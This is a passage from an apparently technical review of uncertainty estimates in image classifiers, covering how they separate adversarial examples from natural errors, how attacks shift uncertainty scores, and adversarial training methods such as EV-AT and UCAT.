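Including natural errors among the negative cases would barely change the AUROC. The AUROC against all clean images is the average of the AUROCs against correct images and against errors, weighted by how common each group is. If a model gets 5% of clean images wrong, and a score separates attacks from correct images with an AUROC of 0.95 but separates them from natural errors no better than chance, the overall AUROC is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.93. Only a separate AUROC for attacks against natural errors would show this weakness, and none of the detection experiments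 described so far includes one.

*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) uses one epistemic score to distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary inputs and, as a separate task, misclassified inputs from correctly classified ones. Terminology also blurs the distinction between attacks and natural errors. The paper's datasets include ImageNet-A, a collection of "natural adversarial examples", which are unmodified photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Under this report's definitions, they are natural errors.

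### Natural errors by uncertainty measure

The same family of measures also detected natural errors made by the ensembles that Schweighofer and colleagues attacked. In one test, they kept only the images with the lowest uncertainty, varied the share kept from 50% to 100%, and summarised the accuracy over that range. The table gives the results in per cent, averaged over four image datasets, with either one network or the average of ten as the classifier.

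| Score | One network classifies | The average classifies |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the one network | 87.50 | 89.20 |
| Predictive entropy of the ensemble | 88.12 | 90.23 |
| Expected entropy | 87.95 | 90.11 |
| Mutual information | 88.12 | 90.07 |
| Disagreement of the one network with each sampled network | 88.23 | 89.17 |
| Baseline | 79.67 | 83.02 |

The last measure before the baseline is the average KL divergence of the single network's prediction from each sampled network's prediction. For the average classifier, a total measure that treats each network in turn as the truth had the best score overall, 90.30.

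When the average is used for classification, expected entropy (aleatoric) and mutual information (epistemic) differ by only 0.04 points, and both are about 7 points above the baseline. The two scores are therefore about equally useful for avoiding natural errors, which fits the high correlation Mucsányi and colleagues found between them on ordinary test images.

Schweighofer and colleagues also measured the AUROC for separating misclassified images from correct ones. A single network's disagreement with the sampled networks was best at detecting that network's own errors, while total uncertainty was best at detecting errors in the averaged prediction. Epistemic measures had also been best at detecting PGD attacks on a single network. One network can be wrong while the others are right whether or not anyone has attacked it, so high disagreement is a reason to distrust the network but only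 weak evidence of an attack.

### Real and adversarial mistakes in the same test

In *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) tested whether uncertainty could pick out the test images most worth labelling, so that they could find a model's mistakes without labelling every image. They used real test images first, then added attacked ones. Their uncertainty scores included the highest class probability and the variance over 50 dropout passes. They judged each score by Kendall's rank correlation between the score and whether the model was wrong.

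The correlation for uncertainty scores was about 0.3 on real images and 0.6 on the mixture. Ma and colleagues suggest that the scores may be even better at separating adversarial from real data than at separating wrong from right predictions. However, much of the increase comes from adding so many misclassified images. If a score has few ties, the standard tie-corrected correlation is

$$\tau = (2A-1)\sqrt{2p(1-p)}$$

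where $A$ is the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones and $p$ is the share of wrong predictions. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, VGG10, got 8% of real test images wrong, so even a perfect score could reach only 0.38. Adding 10,000 successful attacks to the 10,000 real images raises $p$ to 54% and the maximum to 0.70.

We can use this formula to convert the correlations for dropout variance into approximate AUROCs and separate the attacks from the natural errors in the mixture. The comparison group in each cell below is correctly classified real CIFAR-10 images.

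| Network | Natural errors | BIM | DeepFool | FGSM | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG10 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| NetInNet | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

On VGG10, dropout variance detected natural errors better than it detected attacks, but on NetInNet it was slightly worse at detecting natural errors. Adding FGSM images raised its correlation on VGG10 from 0.28 to 0.46 but lowered the implied AUROC. These figures don't support using dropout variance to separate attacks from natural errors. A threshold low enough to catch most attacks would probably flag a similar share of the natural errors.

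Ma and colleagues also saved the intermediate images from FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks, most of which the model still classified correctly. Uncertainty tended to rise from one step to the next. A detector might therefore detect failed attacks, which is useful for security, but an ordinary image near a decision boundary could have similar uncertainty.

### Ambiguous, attacked and unfamiliar images

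Weiss and colleagues tested the scores on several sources of uncertainty separately. They generated images that combine two classes, such as a digit with features of both a 3 and an 8, and included similar images in the training data so that the ambiguous images would not also be unfamiliar to the classifier. They then compared normal images with ambiguous, attacked, corrupted and invalid ones. The invalid images were pictures of clothes given to a digit classifier, or of digits given to a clothing classifier.

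Each cell gives the AUROC against normal images, first on MNIST and then on Fashion-MNIST. The Mahalanobis score is again a distance between internal features, here from the input's features to those of the training images in the predicted class.

| Score | Ambiguous | Attacked | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy, dropout | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
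| Mutual information, dropout | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.61 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |

Mutual information detected ambiguous images better than attacked ones. If it were purely epistemic, it should hardly separate ambiguous images from normal ones, since the training data contained plenty of both. The results don't compare attacked and ambiguous images directly, but we can estimate the AUROC by assuming that every group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width. It would be about 0.36 on MNIST and 0.37 on Fashion-MNIST, so an ambiguous image would usually have higher mutual information than an attacked one.

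Dropout may account for some of this. A deep ensemble's mutual information had an AUROC of only 0.57 for ambiguous Fashion-MNIST images, close to the theoretical prediction, but 0.84 on MNIST. Weiss and colleagues did not test ensembles on attacked images, because their attacks targeted a single model.

The Mahalanobis score separated attacked images from ambiguous ones far better. By the same estimate, its AUROC would be 0.98 on MNIST and 0.94 on Fashion-MNIST. But the score was about as high for corrupted images as for attacked ones, and even higher for invalid images. It measures how unfamiliar an input is, and corrupted and invalid images are also unfamiliar, though nobody designed them to cause an error.

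Using both kinds of score would therefore help. High entropy with a small Mahalanobis distance suggests an ambiguous input, while a large distance suggests an unfamiliar one, possibly an attack. I expect this to work less well on real natural errors than on these generated images, since few of the high-entropy MNIST images were ambiguous.

### Natural errors, outside inputs and attacks together

*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2020) comes closest to a direct test. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose predictions become less certain further from its training points. The one in this paper learns to move the classifier's highest class probability towards 1 when the classifier is right and towards 0 when it is wrong. It returns a mean, which estimates whether the classification is correct, and a variance,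 which measures the uncertainty of that estimate.

They tested this on 125 mostly small datasets from a public collection, adding simulated outside inputs and adversarial samples. In the examples they plot, natural errors tend to have a lower mean than correct classifications. The variance tends to be low for both groups and high for outside inputs and attacks.

The variance detected attacks significantly better than the highest class probability did on 122 datasets and about as well on the other three. This baseline was weak because the simulated attacks always received the highest class probability, which made it no better than chance. The variance detected outside inputs significantly better than the baseline on 101 datasets and significantly worse on nine.

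This is encouraging evidence that attacks and natural errors can differ measurably, but there are two reasons for caution. The variance is low only when an input and the classifier's output for it both resemble the training data, so a natural error on a rare input should also have a high variance. The image test also used house numbers, rather than attacked images, as inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The variance reached an average precision of 86.3% in that test, compared with 83.0% for the highest class probability.

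The variance also did not distinguish attacks from outside inputs. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest adding a third measurement that compares how unusual the input is with how unusual the classifier's output is. They leave this to future research, but it seems sensible because an attack changes the input only slightly but the output a great deal.

### What a flag is worth

Natural errors can far outnumber successful attacks. In an invented example, 10,000 inputs include 100 successful attacks, 500 natural errors and 9,400 clean inputs that the model classifies correctly.

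| Group | Inputs | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Natural errors | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| Correct | 9,400 | 2% | 188 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 568 |

Only 80 of the 568 flags (14%) are attacks. Testing the detector on only attacks and correct inputs would make it look much better, since 80 of 268 flags (30%) would be attacks. Eliminating every false alarm on correct inputs would raise the share of attacks only to 21% (80 of 380 flags).

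The same detector is quite good for deciding when to abstain or ask a person. The model is wrong on 380 of the 568 flagged inputs, or 67%. If a person handles all the flagged inputs, the model's error rate falls from 6% on all inputs to 2.3% on the rest. Whether an error is natural or caused by an attack makes little difference here, because the system should not rely on the prediction in either case.

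Telling attacks apart from natural errors matters when the response depends on the cause. A security team may want to block the sender of an attack or look for related attempts, but in this example 488 of the 568 flags come from people who did nothing wrong. Because only 14% of the flags are attacks, a flag might still justify a closer look at the input, but not an automatic block.

Even without attackers, different causes can call for different responses. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If an unfamiliar implant confuses the model, an expert can label the image and developers can add it to the training data. If the image doesn't contain enough information, the system can report a probability and let the patient decide about further tests. If the input isn't an ultrasound image, the system should raise an alert instead of making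 a prediction.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for text classifiers. The system handles a case automatically if both uncertainties are low, sends it to a person if only aleatoric uncertainty is high, makes it a priority for data collection if only epistemic uncertainty is high, and abstains if both are high. It estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among several prediction heads, and aleatoric uncertainty from a separate output trained on how often human annotators disagreed.

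Mukherjee and colleagues tested the scheme without attacks. If an attack made all the heads confidently agree on a wrong answer, the system would accept that answer automatically. If an attack raised only the epistemic uncertainty, the system would send the input to data collection as if it were a rare natural example. A careful human label could make that input useful for adversarial training, but a wrong label would teach the model the mistake the attacker wanted.

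## Whether uncertainty estimates hold up under attack

The attacks in the detection experiments above targeted only the predicted label, but an attacker can also target the uncertainty score. Detectors tested only against attackers unaware of the score are much less effective against attackers who know about it. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, describe two goals for an attacker who targets the score. Lowering it makes a system accept an input that a person should have checked. Raising it sends human reviewers far more cases than they can handle, as when a hospital orders extra tests for patients whose data were already clear enough for a diagnosis.

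How far an attacker can move the score therefore matters, and so does whether the score still ranks wrong predictions above correct ones after the attack. A score that moves little under attack can still rank predictions badly.

### The uncertainty span

The uncertainty span of an input is the range of uncertainty values that an attacker can reach within the perturbation budget $\mathcal{S}$. Ledda and colleagues measure uncertainty by the entropy of a single network's prediction $f(x)$, so the width of the span is

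$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} H\big(f(x+\delta)\big) \;-\; \min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} H\big(f(x+\delta)\big)$$

If an attacker can move an image's entropy from 0.3 nats to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6, the span is 0.5 nats. Earlier papers each studied attackers with one goal, such as making unfamiliar inputs look familiar or making errors look trustworthy. The span limits all of these attackers, since each has to raise or lower the uncertainty score from its starting value.

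A search may miss the two extremes, so the measured span is a lower limit on the true span. Similarly, measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

### Why adversarially trained models are underconfident

Ledda and colleagues use a two-class model to explain the effect of adversarial training. Suppose images like $x$ belong to class A with probability $z$, and the network assigns A probability $\alpha$. With unlimited data, the ordinary training loss is lowest at $\alpha = z$, so the network's output matches the true ambiguity.

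Now suppose an attacker can lower the probability of the correct class by $\beta$. When the label is A, the loss depends on $\alpha-\beta$, and when it is B, on $1-\alpha-\beta$. The average loss is

$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1), \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \alpha-\tfrac12 = (1-2\beta)\big(z-\tfrac12\big)$$

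Adversarial training thus pulls every prediction towards 50/50. With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the network predicts 0.74 on the clean image, and its entropy is 0.573 nats instead of 0.325. The network is underconfident, meaning that it is right more often than its predicted probabilities imply.

The claim that underconfidence narrows the range of entropy an attacker can reach is less well supported. For the upper end, Ledda and colleagues argue that with two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so an attacker who can't flip the label can't reach the maximum. For the lower end, they argue that if a network's entropy starts higher, it has to fall further to reach any given low value.

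We can check this with the formula. If an attacker can shift the prediction of 0.74 by 0.2 in either direction, the entropy can range from 0.227 to 0.690, a span of 0.463 nats. The span is 0.693 for an undefended network that an attacker can push to any prediction. On an unambiguous image, with $z = 1$, the adversarially trained network predicts 0.8, the attacker can reach anything from 0.6 to 1, and the span is 0.673. An ordinary network predicts 1 on the same image, and its span would be 0.500 if an attacker could shift it by only 0.2. Underconfidence can therefore widen the span on clear images. Adversarial training narrows the span mostly by making $\beta$ small.

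Ledda and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium between network and attacker. With ten classes, a prediction split evenly between two of them lies on a decision boundary but has an entropy of only 0.693 nats, out of a possible 2.303. The argument also assumes unlimited data, which removes epistemic uncertainty, so it does not show how mutual information behaves under attack.

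### Spans of 23 robust models

Ledda and colleagues took 15 CIFAR-10 and eight ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained models. They measured spans on 8,000 test images from each dataset, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

On clean images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models were underconfident, with accuracy exceeding confidence by 0.09 to 0.39, as were seven of the eight ImageNet models. Underconfidence gives some protection against attacks that lower the entropy, because the attacker has to raise confidence to the level of accuracy before the model becomes overconfident. After such an attack, only five of the CIFAR-10 models had become overconfident. Four of the ImageNet models had too, one of them by 0.28.

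An attacker can still considerably change the uncertainty estimates of state-of-the-art robust models. For 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models, the average span was between 0.335 and 0.920 nats, or 15% to 40% of the maximum entropy. For the ImageNet models, it was between 1.348 and 2.272 nats, or 20% to 33%. The remaining CIFAR-10 model had an average span of only 0.149 nats, but Ledda and colleagues mark this value as unreliable because architectures of its type are prone to gradient masking.

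All 23 models had been adversarially trained, so the claim that they have narrower spans than undefended models rests on the theory and on earlier work by some of the same researchers. In that work, attacks with a small budget made an undefended model less uncertain about unfamiliar inputs than about any familiar one.

Robust accuracy predicts the span only loosely. Across the 14 CIFAR-10 models with reliable values, the rank correlation between higher robust accuracy and a narrower span is about 0.44. The model with the narrowest span has a robust accuracy of 52.5%, among the lowest, while the model with the widest span has 63.9%. The narrowest-span model is also one of the least confident on clean images. An attacker has little room to change predictions that are always vague, and even a useless network that gave every image the same prediction would have a span of zero.

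In a second experiment, Ledda and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 test images with 800 images from ten classes that the models had never seen, and used entropy to pick out the unfamiliar ones. They then perturbed only the unfamiliar images, to make them look familiar. At a budget of 8/255, the AUROC for five of the six models fell from between 0.82 and 0.84 to between 0.64 and 0.68. For the sixth, which had the widest span, it fell from 0.840 to 0.348, so the unfamiliar images usually looked more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images.

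The same model was the best of the six when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, with an AUROC that fell only from 0.943 to 0.914 under attack. The other five started between 0.60 and 0.78 on digits. An attacked model can evidently remain uncertain about inputs far from its training data even if it becomes confident about nearby ones, which an attacker doesn't have to move as far.

### Robust accuracy and the ranking of errors

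In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested whether entropy still ranks errors correctly in adversarially trained models. They treat each model as a selective classifier, which abstains when the entropy of its prediction exceeds a threshold. Their main measure is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), where lower is better. The curve plots the share of all inputs that the model accepts and gets wrong against the share that it accepts.

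The AUGRC depends on accuracy as well as ranking. If $e$ is the error rate and $A$ is the AUROC for ranking errors above correct predictions, then, ignoring ties,

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = e(1-e)(1-A) + \tfrac12 e^2$$

For a given $A$ of at least 0.5, fewer errors always mean a lower AUGRC. So if one model is more accurate than another but has a higher AUGRC on the same test, its ranking must be worse.

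Sournac and colleagues found this pattern in several methods. They trained the same network architecture on CIFAR-10 with six existing methods, four kinds of data augmentation and three random seeds. They then tested it on clean images, on images attacked with AutoAttack (a standard battery of strong attacks) at 8/255, and on images with common corruptions such as noise. Averaged over clean and attacked images and over the augmentations, ordinary adversarial training had an accuracy of 68.05% and an AUGRC of 7.85%. IKL-AT, a newer method that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images, raised the accuracy to 69.90% but raised the AUGRC to 8.00%. Adding adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, left the accuracy almost unchanged at 68.07% and raised the AUGRC to 8.02%.

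The table shows four of the methods with the most basic augmentation. TRADES-AWP combines weight perturbation with an older penalty on differences between clean and attacked predictions. Sournac and colleagues propose EV-AT. Accuracies and AUGRCs are percentages, listed in the order clean, attacked, corrupted. The last column gives the AUROC that the formula implies for clean and attacked images.

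| Training method | Accuracy | AUGRC | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1 / 51.6 / 76.1 | 2.79 / 12.32 / 5.58 | 0.87 / 0.98 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9 / 55.9 / 76.6 | 3.58 / 11.26 / 6.49 | 0.81 / 0.94 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0 / 56.2 / 76.7 | 3.48 / 11.27 / 6.40 | 0.81 / 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2 / 55.4 / 79.9 | 2.20 / 10.70 / 4.58 | 0.86 / 0.97 |

IKL-AT classified 4.6 percentage points more of the attacked images correctly than ordinary adversarial training did. This gave it a lower AUGRC on those images even though its ranking was worse, at 0.93 instead of 0.98. Its ranking on clean images was worse by a similar amount.

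Judging by the implied AUROCs, every method in the table ranked errors better on attacked images than on clean ones. Sournac and colleagues' conclusion that uncertainty no longer separates correct from incorrect predictions under attack is therefore too strong. The ranking probably improved because the labels an attacker can flip belong mostly to images on which the network's uncertainty was already high.

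They are right, however, that some confident errors remain. With another augmentation, TRADES-AWP could accept only 26% of attacked images while keeping errors to at most 5% of the accepted predictions. It classified 52% of the attacked images correctly, so a perfect ranking would have let it accept 55%. A ranking that is good on average can still fail among the most confident predictions, which a system acts on without human review.

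### Evidential Adversarial Training

EV-AT, short for Evidential Adversarial Training, trains a network that outputs the parameters $\alpha_k$ of a Dirichlet distribution, as in the evidential models described earlier. Each parameter is 1 plus a non-negative amount of "evidence" for the class, and $\alpha_0$ is again their sum. The total loss adds a term for clean images and a term for attacked ones, with a weight $b$ between them:

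$$L = L_{\mathrm{EV}} + b\,L_{\mathrm{REA}}$$

The first term, the evidential loss, is

$$L_{\mathrm{EV}} = -\log\frac{\alpha_y}{\alpha_0} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, and $\tilde\alpha$ is the list of parameters with the evidence for the correct class removed. The first part is the usual classification loss, applied to the average prediction. The second part penalises evidence for wrong classes by pulling the remaining parameters towards 1, the value that represents no evidence.

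The second term, robust evidence alignment, compares the parameters for the clean image with those for its attacked version:

$$L_{\mathrm{REA}} = D\big(\log\alpha,\ \log\alpha^{\mathrm{adv}}\big)$$

$D$ is the same modified KL divergence that IKL-AT uses. Training uses the perturbation that most increases $D$, rather than the one that most increases the classification loss.

If no $\log\alpha_k$ changes by more than $\rho$, the total evidence $\alpha_0$ changes by at most a factor of $e^{\rho}$ and each predicted probability by at most a factor of $e^{2\rho}$. For $\rho = 0.1$, these limits are changes of about 11% and 22%. Small changes in the probabilities cause only a small change in entropy, so the decision to accept or abstain stays the same unless the entropy was already close to the threshold.

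This loss keeps the attacked prediction close to the clean one. If an attack can move the prediction only a little, it can flip the label only where the network was already uncertain. Errors should therefore have high entropy, even though no term in the loss rewards high uncertainty when an attack succeeds.

Averaged over the four augmentations, EV-AT had an accuracy of 71.84% and an AUGRC of 6.52% on clean and attacked images together. TRADES-AWP, the best of the six existing methods on this combination, had 70.29% and 7.68%. EV-AT also did best on corrupted images. But by the implied AUROCs in the table, it ranks predictions by uncertainty only about as well as ordinary adversarial training does. Its AUGRC is lower because it makes fewer errors, without the decline in ranking seen in the other high-accuracy methods.

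The paper's ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, show where this comes from. All of these use a single augmentation and average over clean and attacked images:

| Version of EV-AT | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 71.51 | 6.67 |
| Without the alignment term | 20.11 | 37.67 |
| Without weight perturbation | 68.46 | 8.21 |
| Ordinary classification loss on clean images | 69.56 | 7.88 |
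| Training attacks that target the classification loss | 71.26 | 6.38 |

As expected, the network collapses without the alignment term, because it then has no defence. EV-AT also needs adversarial weight perturbation, a technique taken from earlier methods. Without it, EV-AT's AUGRC is 8.21, worse than the 7.93 of ordinary adversarial training under the same augmentation. Weight perturbation alone isn't enough either, since TRADES-AWP had an AUGRC of 8.45 with that augmentation. Aiming the training attacks at the evidence seems to bring no benefit, because ordinary attacks gave a slightly lower AUGRC (last row).

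The model abstains based on predictive entropy, so the benchmark tests total uncertainty and does not use the epistemic part separately. AutoAttack is designed to cause wrong labels, not to lower entropy, so these results don't show how EV-AT would rank errors if an attacker targeted its entropy score.

### Falling entropy in CLIP

CLIP is a model trained on pairs of images and captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and choosing the class whose text matches best. It can therefore handle classes without labelled examples of them, which is called zero-shot classification.

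Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, attacked CLIP on 16 image datasets with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. AutoAttack reduced its average accuracy from 64.45% to 0.51%. On most of the datasets, the attack also lowered the entropy of CLIP's predictions, which means CLIP became more confident, and PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack did the same. Smith and Gal found that full-length iterative attacks also made much smaller networks both wrong and more confident.

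Lu and colleagues also split the uncertainty into two parts by turning CLIP's similarities into Dirichlet parameters. If $s_k$ is the similarity between the image and the text for class $k$, on a scale from −1 to 1, then

$$\alpha_k = \exp\!\left(\frac{s_k+1}{0.07}\right)$$

The aleatoric part is the expected entropy under this Dirichlet distribution. The epistemic part is $K/(\alpha_0+K)$ instead of mutual information, where $K$ is the number of classes and $\alpha_0$ is the total evidence, the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. For a given number of classes, it depends only on the total evidence. With two classes, it is 0.02 for the parameters (50, 50) and 0.5 for (1, 1).

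Lu and colleagues report that, across the 16 datasets, attacks can distort both the aleatoric part (how the probability spreads over the classes) and the epistemic part (the total evidence). I would give the epistemic result little weight. Under the formula, even an image with a similarity of zero to every text has an $\alpha_k$ of 1.6 million for each class, so the epistemic part is close to zero for practically any input. To get usable values, they smoothed the parameters and used a different scale for each part, so the sizes of the two parts can't be compared.

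Their remedy, called UCAT, retrains CLIP's image encoder on attacked images and leaves the text encoder alone. Its loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha^{\mathrm{adv}})\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the attacked image, which pulls it towards the text for the correct class. Earlier methods mostly used only this term, which does not train the encoder to preserve the image's similarity to related classes, such as wolf and dog. The second term penalises any difference between the Dirichlet distributions of the attacked and clean images. The penalty grows if an attack makes the prediction more concentrated or raises the total evidence.

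Lu and colleagues report that after this training, attacks no longer lowered the entropy as they did for the original CLIP. UCAT's confidence was also better calibrated than that of the earlier methods under AutoAttack at 2/255. Accuracy improved mainly on clean images. At 1/255, UCAT classified 30.58% of attacked images correctly, compared with 30.52% for the best earlier method, while on clean images it classified 54.17% correctly, compared with 49.91%. It did badly on attacked satellite images, classifying only 2.26% correctly, compared with 11.42% for one of the earlier methods. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how little these images resemble CLIP's training images, which leaves few reliable class relations to preserve.

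The form of the penalty strongly affected clean accuracy. Aligning ordinary probabilities instead of Dirichlet distributions gave about 45%, hardly above the 43.83% without alignment. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence lowered accuracy to 36.72%.

UCAT and EV-AT both train a network to give an attacked image the same uncertainty as the clean one. To the extent that this works, a system can rely on the uncertainty score to decide whether to abstain, but can't use it to detect the attack.

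### Training epistemic uncertainty to rise with distance

Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, took the opposite approach and trained networks to become more uncertain as an image moves away from the training data. They used ensembles of five dropout networks and measured epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, $\hat I$. Each training step perturbs an image $x$ by a random amount $\varepsilon$, up to 0.02 of the pixel range, in the direction that lowers $\hat I$. The loss for the resulting image $x'$ is

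$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x) + 5\left(\frac{\hat I(x')-\hat I(x)}{\log K} - \frac{\varepsilon}{0.02}\right)^{2}$$

The second term is zero only if mutual information rises in proportion to the size of the perturbation, even though the perturbation was chosen to reduce it. At the maximum perturbation, the target rise is $\log K$, the largest possible.

Everett and colleagues evaluated the ensembles at false-positive rates of 1% or less, because people tend to ignore a system that raises more false alarms. They report the area under only that part of the ROC curve, rescaled so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.75 means that the detector catches about half of the unfamiliar inputs, averaged over that range of false-positive rates.

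The table gives this score for detecting unfamiliar inputs, first without an attack and then after a one-step attack that lowers mutual information. "Noise" means images of pure random noise, and the ImageNet subset has 200 classes.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary ensemble | Ordinary adversarial training | Uncertainty training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
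| MNIST | Noise | 0.53 / 0.50 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.97 / 0.69 | 0.99 / 0.64 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 0.99 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.68 / 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 1.00 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 / 0.51 | 0.71 / 0.50 | 0.97 / 0.95 |
| SVHN | Noise | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.87 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
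| ImageNet subset | Adaptiope photographs | 0.53 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.53 |
| ImageNet subset | Noise | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.61 | 0.91 / 0.75 |

The ordinary ensembles did surprisingly badly even without an attacker. At this false-positive rate, an ensemble trained on handwritten digits caught hardly any images of pure noise. Where the ensembles did better, a small perturbation removed most of their detection ability, and ordinary adversarial training didn't help. An attacker can therefore easily suppress the mutual information from these ensembles unless training protects it.

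Uncertainty training helped a lot on the small datasets but much less on larger photographs. According to the paper's abstract, scores improved to 0.75 or more, but three of the twenty are lower: 0.68 for unaltered house numbers, and 0.58 and 0.53 for the Adaptiope photographs. A score of 0.58 means detecting about one in six unfamiliar photographs.

The training is also slower, because the mutual information depends on all five networks and they have to be trained together. On the ImageNet subset, this took 39 GPU-hours instead of 14. Clean accuracy stayed within 2% of the ordinary ensemble's on most datasets but fell by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on the ImageNet subset.

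One result gives reason to doubt the scores under attack. The CIFAR-10 ensemble detected house numbers better after the attack (0.84) than before it (0.68), although the attack was supposed to hide them. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, and the ensemble had learned to respond to that perturbation with higher uncertainty. Everett and colleagues leave stronger, iterative attacks to future research, so the high scores so far show resistance to only one weak attack, and some of that resistance could be due to gradient masking.

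The experiments also tested only unfamiliar inputs, not attacked versions of familiar ones. The loss should in principle help with those too, since it ties uncertainty to perturbation size. But its largest perturbation, 0.02, is about 5/255, well below the 8/255 limit within which adversarial training trains a classifier to stay correct. A network trained with this loss should therefore be highly uncertain about an image that differs from a training image by an amount few people would notice. That might expose many attacks, but it might also flag slightly noisy photographs.

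## What it means for a training sample to matter for robustness

Knowing which samples matter could save much of the computation that adversarial training needs. Epistemic uncertainty is a natural candidate for finding them, but whether it works depends on how importance is measured. Researchers use several measures, which can rank the same samples in opposite orders.

### The effect of removing a sample

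The most direct definition compares two training runs. If $R(\mathcal{D})$ is the robust accuracy on test images after adversarial training on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the importance of sample $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = R(\mathcal{D}) - R(\mathcal{D}\setminus\{i\})$$

A positive value means that the sample helps. A negative value means that the model would be more robust without it.

Leave-one-out retraining on all of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take 50,001 training runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this approach typically infeasible and describes the usual substitute, influence functions, which use derivatives to estimate how a model would change if one sample counted slightly more or less. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) finds that these estimates are often imprecise and tend to be too small, especially when a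 model has many parameters relative to its training samples. According to *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025), adding noise to the training data or removing a few samples can also change the resulting rankings of samples considerably.

Removing a large group of samples at once is much more practical. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, then removed 10,000 from either end of the ranking:

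| Removed from adversarial training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10's training images raises robust accuracy by 1.56 percentage points, so by the direct definition those images have negative importance for robust accuracy, although they help clean accuracy. The gain means that 156 more of the 10,000 test images are classified correctly under attack, or one for every 64 training images removed. The effect of removing a single image would be too small to distinguish from the random variation between training runs.

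A sample's importance also depends on what else is in the dataset. If two photographs are nearly identical, removing either one has little effect on robustness, but removing both may reduce it a lot. *Data Pruning* (2026) argues that redundant and contradictory samples make the right order of removal less clear than the literature often suggests.

### Six cheaper measures

In practice, researchers rank samples with proxies that they can compute from one or a few training runs:

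- **Loss.** Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, average the loss on a sample's attacked version over all training epochs (passes through the data).
- **Distance to the decision boundary, or margin.** Maroto and Frossard (2024), in *PUMA*, use the size of the perturbation that DeepFool finds.
- **Ease of attack.** Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, use "learning stability", the share of epochs in which the network classifies the attacked sample correctly.
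- **Variation during training.** This is how much the prediction for a sample changes from epoch to epoch. Dynamic-uncertainty pruning relies on it.
- **Total uncertainty** (predictive entropy).
- **Epistemic uncertainty** (mutual information).

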